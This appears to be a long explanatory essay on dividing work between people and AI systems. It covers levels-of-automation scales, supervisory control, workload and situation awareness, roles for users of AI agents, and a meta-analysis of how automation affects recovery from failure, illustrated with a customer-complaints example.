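# Levels of Automation and the Flexible Division of Tasks Between People and AI

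## Basic ideas about dividing work between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person does and which parts a machine does. Psychologists and engineers began studying it after the Second World War, first for air traffic control and later for cockpits, power stations and factories. It now comes up in ordinary office work because AI systems can read, search, write and use software. The machine's share can be anything from nothing to the whole job, and it can stay fixed or change during the work.

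Take someone who answers customer complaints for an online shop and has an AI system to help. They could split a day's work in at least four ways:

- By task. The AI sorts the incoming messages and compiles the weekly report on what went wrong, and the person writes to the customers.
- By case. The AI answers complaints about late parcels from start to finish. The person deals with anyone who reports an injury or threatens to sue.
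- By step. Every complaint passes through both of them: the AI finds the order and drafts a reply, and the person decides on the refund and sends the message.
- By moment. The person answers everything on a quiet morning, then hands over part of the queue when a warehouse fault brings in three hundred messages before noon.

The shop can also combine these, for instance by giving the AI late parcels only on busy days. Two shops could give the AI the same number of hours of work and still leave their staff with very different jobs. Staff who never see the late parcels may not notice that one courier is losing most of them, while staff who approve every draft will notice but may spend the whole day approving drafts.

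### The Fitts list

In 1951, the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a research plan for air traffic control that included eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. These statements are the best-known attempt at a general rule for dividing tasks between people and machines.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light and sound | Reacting fast and applying force smoothly |
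| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning (from examples to a general rule) | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

Read literally, the list assigns each function to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. But Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They also distrusted the arrangement this method tends to produce, in which the machine does the work and a person watches in case it breaks down, because people who watch for rare events get bored and stop paying attention. They preferred to have machines check people.

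In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries about Fitts's eleven statements. Respondents rated machines above people on detection, perception and long-term memory, half of the abilities Fitts had credited to people. The survey measured opinion, not ability, but it also predates current language models, so the list of human advantages has, if anything, become shorter since.

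Even an up-to-date list would face a deeper objection. Comparing functions one at a time suggests that a designer can give one to the machine without changing the rest of the job. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, call this the substitution myth. If the AI takes all the easy complaints, the person is left with an unbroken run of difficult ones, without the easy ones that used to give some relief. Johnson and colleagues favour an "Un-Fitts" view, in which the aim is for people and machines to make each other more capable, and dividing up the work is only part of that. Researchers still start from the original list, though, as Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) did in *Fitts' List Revisited* for an experiment on how a person and a robot should share a physical task.

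### Supervisory control

Once a machine can carry out long stretches of work by itself, the person's role starts to look like a manager's. In supervisory control, as Johnson and colleagues define it, people allocate tasks to one or more machines and then monitor them. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who in the 1970s described an operator controlling a physical process through a computer that stood in between. (The same work produced a ten-level scale of automation that designers have cited, and critics attacked, ever since.)

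The supervisor repeats a cycle of five activities. In the complaints office, the person plans by deciding which refunds are acceptable, then instructs the AI accordingly. They monitor its replies and make small corrections. They intervene when something goes wrong, perhaps by taking over a conversation. They learn from the result and use what they learned in the next plan. These activities take different amounts of time. A correction takes seconds, but the supervisor may need a month to learn that the refund rule was too generous.

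Much of the attraction is that one person can supervise many machines in this way, but the supervisor cannot follow everything. They see the process largely through what the computer displays, so a bad summary can hide a problem that they would have spotted at once if they were doing the work by hand.

### Mental workload and situation awareness

Researchers compare divisions of work by measuring both the output and the effects on the person. One such effect is mental workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the work takes up. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treated it as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. In their account, workload depends on the task, the circumstances, and the person's skills and perceptions, so the same hundred complaints create a higher workload for a new employee than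 for an experienced one.

NASA-TLX, the questionnaire that came out of this work, is the most familiar measure. The person rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed (where a high rating means badly). Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, explains the weighting. The person looks at every possible pair of the six scales and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. Six scales make fifteen pairs, so each scale gets a weight between 0 and 5 and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is a weighted average:

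score = (weight₁ × rating₁ + … + weight₆ × rating₆) / 15

Suppose the complaints handler rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 50, performance at 30 and physical demand at 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 990 / 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 50. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions, and neither was consistently better. She also thought the field was a long way from a usable "redline", a score above which workload is too high. The questionnaire is therefore much better for comparing how demanding two arrangements are than for judging whether either is acceptable.

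The other usual measure is performance on a secondary task. The experimenter gives the person a second, simple job, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and asks them to put the main work first. If they respond slowly or miss tones, the main work is leaving them little spare capacity. This method doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own workload, but the second job can disturb the main one, and it mostly detects the kinds of load that compete with the second job. For example, a person straining to read a crowded screen can still hear the tone well.

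Results on the main task cannot replace either measure. As Hart points out, someone may do a hard task well but under unacceptable strain, and watching a screen where almost nothing happens can be exhausting.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the complaints handler, that could be seeing that forty messages mention the same kettle, realising that a batch is faulty, and expecting many returns next week. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, similarly asks designers to present information so that users can quickly recognise the system's state, understand it and predict where it is heading.

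Automation can weaken this awareness in more than one way. Christopher Wickens, writing in Hancock and colleagues, distinguishes complacency, in which people rely too much on the machine and stop checking it, from the loss of the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember an action better when they came up with it themselves. So a person may read every reply the AI sends and still have a poor grasp of what the shop has promised its customers. Researchers call this person "out of the loop".

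### Static, adaptive and adaptable allocation

The Fitts list leads most naturally to static allocation, in which the designer fixes the division of work in advance. The alternatives let the division change during the work. The system makes the changes in adaptive allocation, while the person makes them in adaptable allocation. The U.S. National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) draws the same distinction, but usage elsewhere is looser. The FAA, for example, uses "adaptive automation" for flexible, real-time allocation in general.

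An adaptive system needs a trigger. The National Academies list several: a set period of time, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance, physiological signals, or a prediction from a model of the person. Some US Air Force fighters, for example, have a system triggered by an event: it takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In the complaints office, the AI might start answering late-parcel messages by itself whenever the queue passed a hundred.

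Under adaptable allocation, the person would look at the queue and make that decision. One advantage is that the person knows the change is coming and can prepare for it. Mixtures are possible too, such as a system that proposes a change and waits for the person to accept it.

### The argument for selective delegation

Delegation means giving another party a task, with limits on how to do it, while keeping the authority to take the task back. The argument for selective delegation, which has four premises, is that people should be able to choose which parts of their work to hand over and when.

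The relative abilities of people and AI vary between tasks and between cases of the same task. The AI may find an order faster than the person but be worse at recognising a customer in distress. It may write an excellent reply to one complaint and a useless one to the next, because the next concerns a product that went on sale yesterday. The FAA tells designers to automate only what machines do well, to leave people the tasks that call for flexibility in unpredictable conditions, and to limit the system to suggesting actions where risk and uncertainty are greater. If abilities vary this much, handing the AI everything or nothing will give some of the work to whoever does it worse. But work can also be divided too finely. The FAA advises against automating part of a routine that practised people perform as a single unit, since this brings no benefit and may get in their way.

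A person's need for help changes over time. A fixed amount of automation that suits a busy period will leave the same person with too little to do in a quiet one. The FAA wants automation to help most when workload is highest and somewhat less when it is lowest. It describes poor designs that do the reverse, reducing pilots' work during the cruise, when they have little to do, and adding to it around take-off and landing.

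Doing part of the work keeps a person able to take over the rest, because they stay aware of the current situation and keep their skills in practice. Fitts and his co-authors argued that an air traffic controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic for a short time beforehand. Skill fades over months without practice. If the AI goes down in November and the complaints handler last decided a refund in March, they may be slow and unsure even with every fact in front of them. How well a person does a task by hand after the automation fails is called return-to-manual performance. Selective delegation should protect it as long as people keep doing some of the work themselves.

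People also have an interest in choosing which tasks they do themselves. The FAA notes that automation can affect job satisfaction and self-worth, and that users prefer to be in control. Our complaints handler may enjoy writing to customers and hate compiling the weekly report, but an allocation based purely on ability could easily give the letters to the machine and leave the handler with the report. The FAA also requires designers to keep the user in command, partly because the user is responsible for the result. People's interest in choosing their tasks would matter even if letting them choose made no difference to the quality of the work.

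These premises support different amounts of freedom. A designer who understood the differences in ability could build them into a fixed split. Changing needs call for a split that changes, but an adaptive system could make the changes. Keeping people in practice might even mean giving them work they would rather hand over. Only the interest in choosing directly supports letting the person decide. For the other premises, the case for selective delegation depends on whether people can decide well and with little enough effort to make it worthwhile.

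### Two difficulties

Deciding whether to give a task to an AI and checking the result both take effort. Suppose a complaint takes six minutes to answer by hand, while deciding whether to give it to the AI takes half a minute and checking the draft takes three. If one draft in five is so bad that the person has to start again, using the AI takes an average of 4.7 minutes per complaint (3.5 minutes plus a fifth of six), a modest saving. If half the drafts are that bad, the average rises to 6.5 minutes, and it would be faster to write every reply by hand. Checking often takes the most time because, to know whether a refund is right, someone has to open the order and read the history, which is most of the work of answering the complaint by hand.

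People want help most when they are busiest, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for arranging it. The National Academies acknowledge that operators may become too busy to change the level of automation, and that adaptable automation can add to their manual workload. According to the FAA, learning when to doubt the machine may be a further burden.

People may also choose badly. The FAA separates misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is ignoring it or turning it off when it would help. Misuse can mean failing to notice a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or accepting its decision despite evidence against it. Disuse often has to do with trust, which people find harder to regain after a failure than to build in the first place. A complaints handler who once had to apologise for an absurd AI reply might refuse its help with late parcels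 for months, however well it now handles them. (The FAA has a third category, abuse, for managers and designers who put automation in badly, so users are not the only ones who make poor choices.)

People also cannot always tell when they need help. The FAA warns that fatigue can keep them from recognising when to use automation. Conversely, Hart and Staveland observe that people who consider their workload excessive may behave as though they are overloaded, dropping tasks or lowering their standards, even when the demands on them are objectively low.

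## How partial automation is described

A complaints handler who says that the AI "helps with refunds" could mean that it looks up the order, recommends an amount, or pays the refund and tells the handler afterwards. Engineers needed more exact terms once computers began to share control of machines, and the ones they still use most come from a report on undersea robots.

### The ten levels

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance, for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. To describe how much of this work a computer could take over, they broke a single decision into small acts: finding the options, selecting one, starting the action and reporting on it. Their ten levels of automation differ in who does each act.

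| Level | Finds the options | Selects the action | Starts the action | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person, who turns the job over to the computer to carry out | – |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person | – |
| 3 | Computer | Computer suggests one option, person may pick another | Person | – |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Person, who may decline | – |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Computer, if the person approves | – |
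| 6 | Computer | Computer | Computer, after giving the person time to stop it | – |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Always |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Only if the person asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Computer, which also decides whether to do the job at all | Only if the computer decides to |

At level 4 in the complaints office, the AI picks a £20 refund and the person either pays it or doesn't. At level 5 the person clicks "approve" and the AI pays. At level 6 the AI announces that it will pay at noon unless someone objects, and at level 7 it pays and sends a note. I think the biggest change for the person is between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 all the refunds go out even if the person is at lunch, instead of waiting for approval.

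Most people know the scale from a shorter list, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) printed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* and later authors copied. The 1978 table had separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does at every level. The short list replaced them with one line per level, nearly always about the computer. Without the human's column, readers can easily mistake the scale for a measure of how advanced the machine is, and *Human control of AI systems* notes that the scale still influences how organisations think about a machine's sophistication.

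The lowest level of the scale also changed. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the original version as one in which the person does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. In the short list, the computer offers no assistance at level 1, and a slide from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, uses the stronger phrase "no automation". These later descriptions make little sense on the seabed, where the only arm belongs to the machine. The original scale was about who makes a decision and barely covered who does the physical work afterwards.

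David Kaber and Mica Endsley later built another ten-level scale. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* says that it runs from manual control to full automation and details who has which function at each level. The person, the computer or both together can have each of four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber used the scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) to find out whether intermediate levels would keep operators involved, because earlier research had mostly treated allocation as all or nothing. The same level number can mean different things on this scale and on Sheridan and Verplank's older one. At level 5, the person still selects the action on Kaber and Endsley's scale, but the computer has already selected it on Sheridan and Verplank's.

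### Four stages and the profile of a system

A level of automation describes one decision, but most systems do several kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens sorted this work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The meaning of a level is less obvious at the early stages, where there is no action to approve. *Algorithms in the court*, a survey of how fair people would find automation in different parts of a judge's work, explained the levels to its respondents. When a computer gathers information at a low level, it collects and displays the material and offers filters. At an intermediate level it also highlights what is relevant, and at a high level it ranks what it displays. At the full level it filters and ranks everything without displaying any of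 it, so the judge never learns what it left out.

A hospital offers a good example of a system with different levels at different stages. A patient's blood pressure is falling after an operation. A monitor picks this up and raises an alert. Software combines the reading with the patient's temperature and blood tests and reports that the likely cause is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The physician chooses the drug and the dose, and a pump infuses it at the rate they set. Marking the level at each stage gives the system's profile:

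| Stage | In the hospital | Manual | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The monitor tracks the patient and raises the alert | | | | ● |
| Analysing it | The software names a diagnosis | | | | ● |
| Selecting an action | The physician chooses the treatment | ● | | | |
| Carrying it out | The pump delivers the drug | | | | ● |

Averaging the four rows would suggest a hospital with a medium level of automation in every row, which would be a very different place to work. The profile shows that the physician has exactly one job, which depends on information from two machines.

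The profile also makes the stages look more separate than they are. Suppose the software diagnoses sepsis, but the patient is actually bleeding internally, which also lowers blood pressure. The physician is free to choose any treatment, and chooses a good one for sepsis. The profile would class the selection stage as entirely manual, even though the software's diagnosis largely determined the choice. How much the person decides depends on whether they can see and question the analysis, for instance by looking at the blood tests themselves.

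### Degree of automation

Researchers need a way to rank automation profiles to study whether "more" automation helps or harms. Degree of automation ranks them by combining level and stage. A profile ranks higher if it has a higher level at the same stage, or the same level at a later stage. If the hospital's software also starts to recommend a treatment, and nothing else changes, the degree of automation goes up.

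Some pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. For example, one product might read a scan and report a single diagnosis, without showing the image or any alternatives, which is a high level of automation at an early stage. A rival product might leave the diagnosis to the physician and then list every treatment for it, which is a low level at a later stage. The first is more automated by level and the second by stage, and the definition includes no rule for weighing level against stage.

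Let (s, l) stand for automation at stage s and level l. Then (s₁, l₁) has a lower degree than (s₂, l₂) if s₁ ≤ s₂ and l₁ ≤ l₂, and at least one inequality is strict. If s₁ < s₂ but l₁ > l₂, neither has the higher degree, so this is a partial order. A designer could still produce a ranking by giving each stage a score and adding up the scores, but someone who thought that selecting a treatment mattered twice as much as gathering data would get a different ranking of the same two products.

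Ranks also don't show how much more automated one system is than another. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe how researchers use ranks to pool experiments, as in the best-known meta-analysis of the subject. Within each experiment, researchers rank the versions of the system from least to most automated and rank the results as well. They then calculate a correlation, Kendall's tau, from how often the two rankings agree about a pair of versions. Tau is +1 if they always agree and −1 if they never do. Because each ranking covers only one experiment, the most automated version in one laboratory may automate less than the least automated version in another. Jamieson and Skraaning applied the method to one of their own experiments and still had doubts about whether it supports conclusions about performance, workload or situation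 awareness.

### User roles for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, browsers and command lines. It may make hundreds of small decisions in an hour, too many for anyone to assign each a level of automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead classifies the whole working relationship by the role left to the user.

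| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request, or suggests things without carrying them out | Plans and directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Plans with the user and works on its own share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks, takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the work for long stretches, and asks for advice | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
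| Approver | Works alone, and asks only when it gets stuck or faces a risky step | Supplies what is missing, says yes or no |
| Observer | Works alone throughout | Watches, and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate these roles with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator does the searching, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the operator clicks a button. A collaborator might give the agent the reading and work on the hypotheses and data analysis themselves. A consultant reads the agent's plan but can't edit it directly, though they could tell the agent to leave out the data until the two have agreed on the research questions.

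The step from collaborator to consultant matters most for anyone who wants to delegate only some of the work. A collaborator who sees the agent inventing references can take over that part and finish it. A consultant still has authority over the result, but may be unable to do any of the work directly and only be able to pause the agent and send it instructions.

These roles also don't map neatly onto Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. An approver's agent might make three hundred web searches without asking, then stop before spending any money. It would be around level 7 or 8 for the searches and at level 5 for the purchase.

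Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. In their example, the model, the tools and the computer it runs on stay the same across all five roles, and only the user's required involvement changes. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends heavily on an agent's tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

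I think developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, but the agent's capability roughly limits how much is sensible for a given task. Developers can always make an agent ask for approval more often. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that helps people explore data, describes a similar change. Voyager designed whole charts, while its successor, Voyager 2, specified only part of each chart and let users edit the rest. But developers can't make a weak agent useful without supervision on a hard job by removing the requests for approval. Feng and colleagues' example of an autonomous agent with limited capability is confined to simple, well-defined tasks.

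Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, divides things up further by separating autonomy from initiative. Autonomy here means the scope of the task that the person assigns to the AI. Initiative is how far the AI acts on its own instead of waiting for the person. The two can vary independently, which gives four scenarios:

| | The AI waits for the person | The AI takes the initiative |
|---|---|---|
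| Small scope | Instruction: the handler asks for a draft, dislikes the tone and rewrites the request | Assistance: the AI spots an order number and opens the order while the handler types |
| Large scope | Delegation: the handler gives the AI all the late parcels | Co-creation: the handler and the AI rework the refund policy, and both make proposals |

Weiss matches each scenario to a kind of work. Instruction suits people who know how to do something but have not yet put it into words. Delegation suits well-understood, self-contained tasks, assistance suits work that mixes demanding thought with routine, and co-creation suits work that needs several perspectives. The scenarios assume an expert who can judge the AI's output and has already decided to use it, so they offer little to a new employee or to someone still deciding whether to use AI.

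The distinction is still useful because the five roles blur whether an agent acts without being asked. An operator, in Feng and colleagues' sense, might have an agent that stays silent until called, or one that keeps proposing search terms. Both agents leave every decision to the user, but only the second can interrupt. For someone whose attention is already stretched, interruptions could matter more than who approves each decision.

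### The objection that people and machines are not interchangeable

Critics say the scales repeat the substitution myth of the Fitts list by treating people and machines as functionally interchangeable. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this objection in 2002, and the National Academies list them among the critics who hold it. In the complaints office, going from level 4 to level 5 may change more than who makes the payment. A handler who can approve refunds at a click may get through many more cases and look at each one less closely.

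Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens would probably have accepted much of this. They said that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, and that it can create new coordination work. They wanted designers to choose stages and levels based first on the effects on human performance, and then on the automation's reliability and the consequences of errors. So the objection applies most to people who pick a level from the list and assume that the rest of the job will stay the same.

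### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argue that levels of automation focus designers on the wrong thing. Johnson and colleagues had already objected in 2011 that function allocation, supervisory control, adaptive automation and several other approaches all relied on levels of autonomy to decide who gets which task. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, or what each party needs from the other to do its own part well.

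In the footstep-planning example, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground. The operator could place every footstep by hand, which is slow, or planning software could place them all, which is fast but risky if the software misjudges a loose block. Combining the two can work better. The operator marks the destination, the software proposes a path, and the operator moves any footstep that looks wrong before the robot sets off.

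For this to work, the operator and the robot need three things from each other:

- Observability, meaning that each can see what matters about the other's state and about the task. The operator has to see the planned footsteps on a picture of the actual ground.
- Predictability, meaning that each can rely on what the other will do. If the operator moves one footstep, the software shouldn't quietly rearrange the other eleven.
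- Directability, meaning that each can influence the other's behaviour. The operator must be able to move a single footstep, or stop the robot halfway.

It is hard to say what level of automation this is. If the operator accepts ten footsteps and moves two, the arrangement resembles level 5 for the ten and level 3 for the two. More importantly, a designer who chose the right level would still not know that the footsteps and the ground have to appear in the same picture, and without that picture the operator may miss the loose block.

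This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it identifies information that a designer needs and no level contains. It applies just as well to office work. Two systems at level 5 can both ask the complaints handler to approve a refund, but one shows the customer's messages and the refund rule alongside the amount, while the other shows only a button. The handler can check the refund in the first system but can do little more than guess in the second. The drawback of coactive design is that somebody has to work out these requirements separately for each task, and the result is much harder to summarise or compare across systems than a number.

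### Human control as a separate dimension

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single scale on which more automation always means less human control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, each of which can be low or high.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Cameras, home appliances, surgical robots |
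| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

Shneiderman thinks that complex, poorly understood tasks should combine high automation with high human control, and that designers have missed this possibility because they learned to treat the two as opposite ends of a single scale. He doesn't recommend the combination for every task, since an airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they enjoy doing it themselves.

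He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a system that could act on a reading from a single sensor. The system's designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Excessive human control can also be dangerous, so aircraft have interlocks, such as one that prevents a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground.

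One could reply that the top right corner appears only because Shneiderman looks at whole products. A photographer chooses the subject and the moment, while the camera sets the focus and exposure. If each function is rated separately, choosing the subject is manual and setting the exposure is automatic, so a profile with a level for each function would describe the camera without a second dimension.

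That reply works for a cheap camera but not for one that lets the photographer brighten the picture or take over the exposure entirely. Such a camera may set the exposure itself in 99 photographs out of 100, and the photographer still has control in the hundredth. The ten levels mostly describe who acts in a particular decision, while Shneiderman is also interested in a person's power to step in, even when they don't use it. Selective delegation depends on that power, so his second dimension is worth keeping even for people who find the first adequate.

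Critics of levels of automation disagree about what should replace them. Johnson and colleagues want machines to function more like teammates, whereas Shneiderman says that computers are not teammates and that designers should stop thinking of them that way.

### The dispute over levels as a design tool

Kaber and Endsley have defended the scales against these criticisms, and the National Academies summarise their answers. A system can move between levels during the work, which answers the complaint that the scales only suit static allocation. The scales also give a definite meaning to "semi-autonomous", which could otherwise describe almost anything from a spelling checker to a self-driving lorry. And designers have to make the decisions the scales describe, such as whether an AI pays a refund before or after a person has seen it. These answers seem correct to me, but they show only that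 designers need some description of who does what, which might be a profile or a list of requirements instead of a ranking.

The most ambitious claim made for levels of automation is that they offer a systematic way, based in cognitive theory, to determine how automation affects situation awareness, workload and performance. If so, a designer could look up a level and learn what to expect from it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years running realistic simulator studies of complex process control, don't believe this. They found such models of little use for predicting results in those studies, and point out that most of the supporting experiments used students in laboratory tasks. They accept that the predictions may hold for simple work.

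According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that individual experiments conflict and wants finer-grained levels, but he defends the existing levels as handy and as the best researchers can offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. Wickens is more hopeful in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that the trade-off model built on degree of automation can meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify it in some respects and elaborate it in others.

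Experience in industry mostly supports the sceptics. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy, then dropped them after using them in training and operations. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director (a display that guides their steering) in different combinations, which don't form a hierarchy. The revised policies let pilots use whichever combination suits the situation. In 2014, the chief software architect of a production group at the oilfield company Schlumberger told a workshop on drilling automation that his technical section had been reviewing the levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

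The car industry still uses the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels, which run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself in any situation. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the 2016 version leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both intervene in the driving. The scale may work well enough for regulators and advertisers, but drivers can't work out everything their car might do from its level alone.

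According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, one conceptual criticism Kaber lists is that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. If the AI announces a refund at level 6, the handler is busy with another customer, and the money goes to a fraudster at noon, the handler could have stopped it under that level. Whether they should have depends on the shop's rules, and perhaps on a court's decision.

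Levels remain useful for more modest purposes. Experimenters can use them to state briefly how two versions of the same system differ, and researchers can use them to ask about one kind of automation at a time, as in the survey on courts. Levels can also reveal gaps in a field. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* sorted its systems by the ten levels and found examples of only five. At the highest of these, the system acts by itself and then informs the person. One system operated at more than one level because it had a simplified module that recommended a single next step.

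For design, the 1978 layout is a better starting point than the famous short list. A shop that wants the AI to handle refunds could write down what the AI and the person each do at every stage, along with what the person needs to see and how they can step in. That would answer most of the critics' questions without the shop having to decide which level it had reached.

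## What more automation does to performance and to recovery from failure

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long expected more automation to improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails, because by then the person knows less about what is going on and has had less practice. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. One of their examples is software that helps surgeons orient themselves inside the body. With a more automated version, surgeons should usually be faster and more accurate, but get into worse trouble when the software is wrong.

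The case for selective delegation rests partly on the premise that doing some of the work keeps a person able to take over the rest. If people recover from failures equally well however much they delegate, there is little reason to keep any of the work for practice. If recovery does depend on how much they delegate, it would help to know which part of the work to keep.

### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

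In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Wickens, pooled the 18 experiments they found that had compared at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as aviation and process control. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the team used Kendall's tau to compare how each experiment's versions ranked by automation and by results. They ranked fully manual work as the least automated and counted a difference in results only if it was statistically significant. If an experiment compares three versions and each does significantly better than the next less automated one, tau is 1. If only the most automated version does significantly better than the others, the other two tie and tau is 0.82. The team averaged tau across the experiments that measured a given outcome, then used a t-test to check whether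 the average differed significantly from zero.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | t | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | −2.18 | −1.40 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | −1.28 | −1.36 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | −1.81 | −1.37 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. Of 16 experiments, one found the opposite and three found no relation. The harm to return-to-manual performance is less consistent, appearing in five of the nine experiments.

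The workload result does not reach the team's own critical value. The team reports a p-value of 0.056 for it, but a t of −1.28 from twelve experiments gives about 0.11. More automation went with lower workload in six of the experiments, showed no relation in four, and went with higher workload in two, perhaps because supervising a machine also takes work. The critical values are also lenient, allowing a 10% chance of a false positive. At the more usual 5%, the result for situation awareness would be borderline.

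Tau doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a value of −0.34 doesn't mean that people did 34% worse. An experiment in which automation slowed recovery by two seconds can have the same tau as one in which it slowed recovery by twenty minutes, provided both differences were significant. The method also counts a non-significant difference as a tie, so it treats a small experiment that missed a real effect the same as a large one that ruled out an effect.

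The averages still give designers a reason for caution, because the team concluded that each step up in automation seemed to bring some additional risk. The pooled results showed no medium level that gave most of the benefit without impairing recovery from failure, which some earlier researchers had hoped for. In the two experiments with the steepest trade-off between routine and return-to-manual performance, situation awareness also fell considerably as automation increased. That fits the usual explanation that people recover badly because they have lost track of the system, but two experiments are too few to establish it.

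### Why the choice of action may be the part to keep

The team then looked for conditions that made the trade-off worse. It seemed to be worse when the extra automation crossed the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. In the hospital example, software crosses this boundary when it goes from naming sepsis to recommending a drug. The participants' expertise and the number of tasks they had to do at once didn't seem to matter.

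Six experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary. In these experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and that with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is the generation effect. For example, a physician who has been choosing the treatments remembers what the patient has had and why, and can carry on if the software goes down.

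The −0.90 correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Both were laboratory experiments by the same research group, and two of its members also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Since this is the best-known number in favour of leaving the choice of action to people, other groups should repeat the experiments before designers treat the boundary as a fact about people in general.

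The team's advice is modest enough to hold despite this. Where recovery from failure is a serious concern, they would keep people at least partly involved in selecting actions and carrying them out. The complaints handler, for example, would let the AI find the order and summarise its history, but would decide on the refund without a suggestion from the AI. If the AI then failed, the handler would at least have recent practice in making refund decisions.

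Having a person choose the action gives them practice at choosing, which protects more against an AI that stops working than against one that gets the analysis wrong. If the AI summarises the wrong customer's order, the handler may choose a refund that makes sense for that customer but not for the one they are helping. To catch a bad summary, the handler would need to look at some of the orders themselves.

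In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested a division at nearly this point. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had three jobs to do at once: follow a flight path, watch five lights and four gauges and correct any that strayed, and deal with targets on the ground. Only the targeting was automated. In the manual trials, the pilot found the target, recognised its shape and picked the weapon that would destroy it. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer did all of this, and the pilot counted how many targets it had destroyed correctly.

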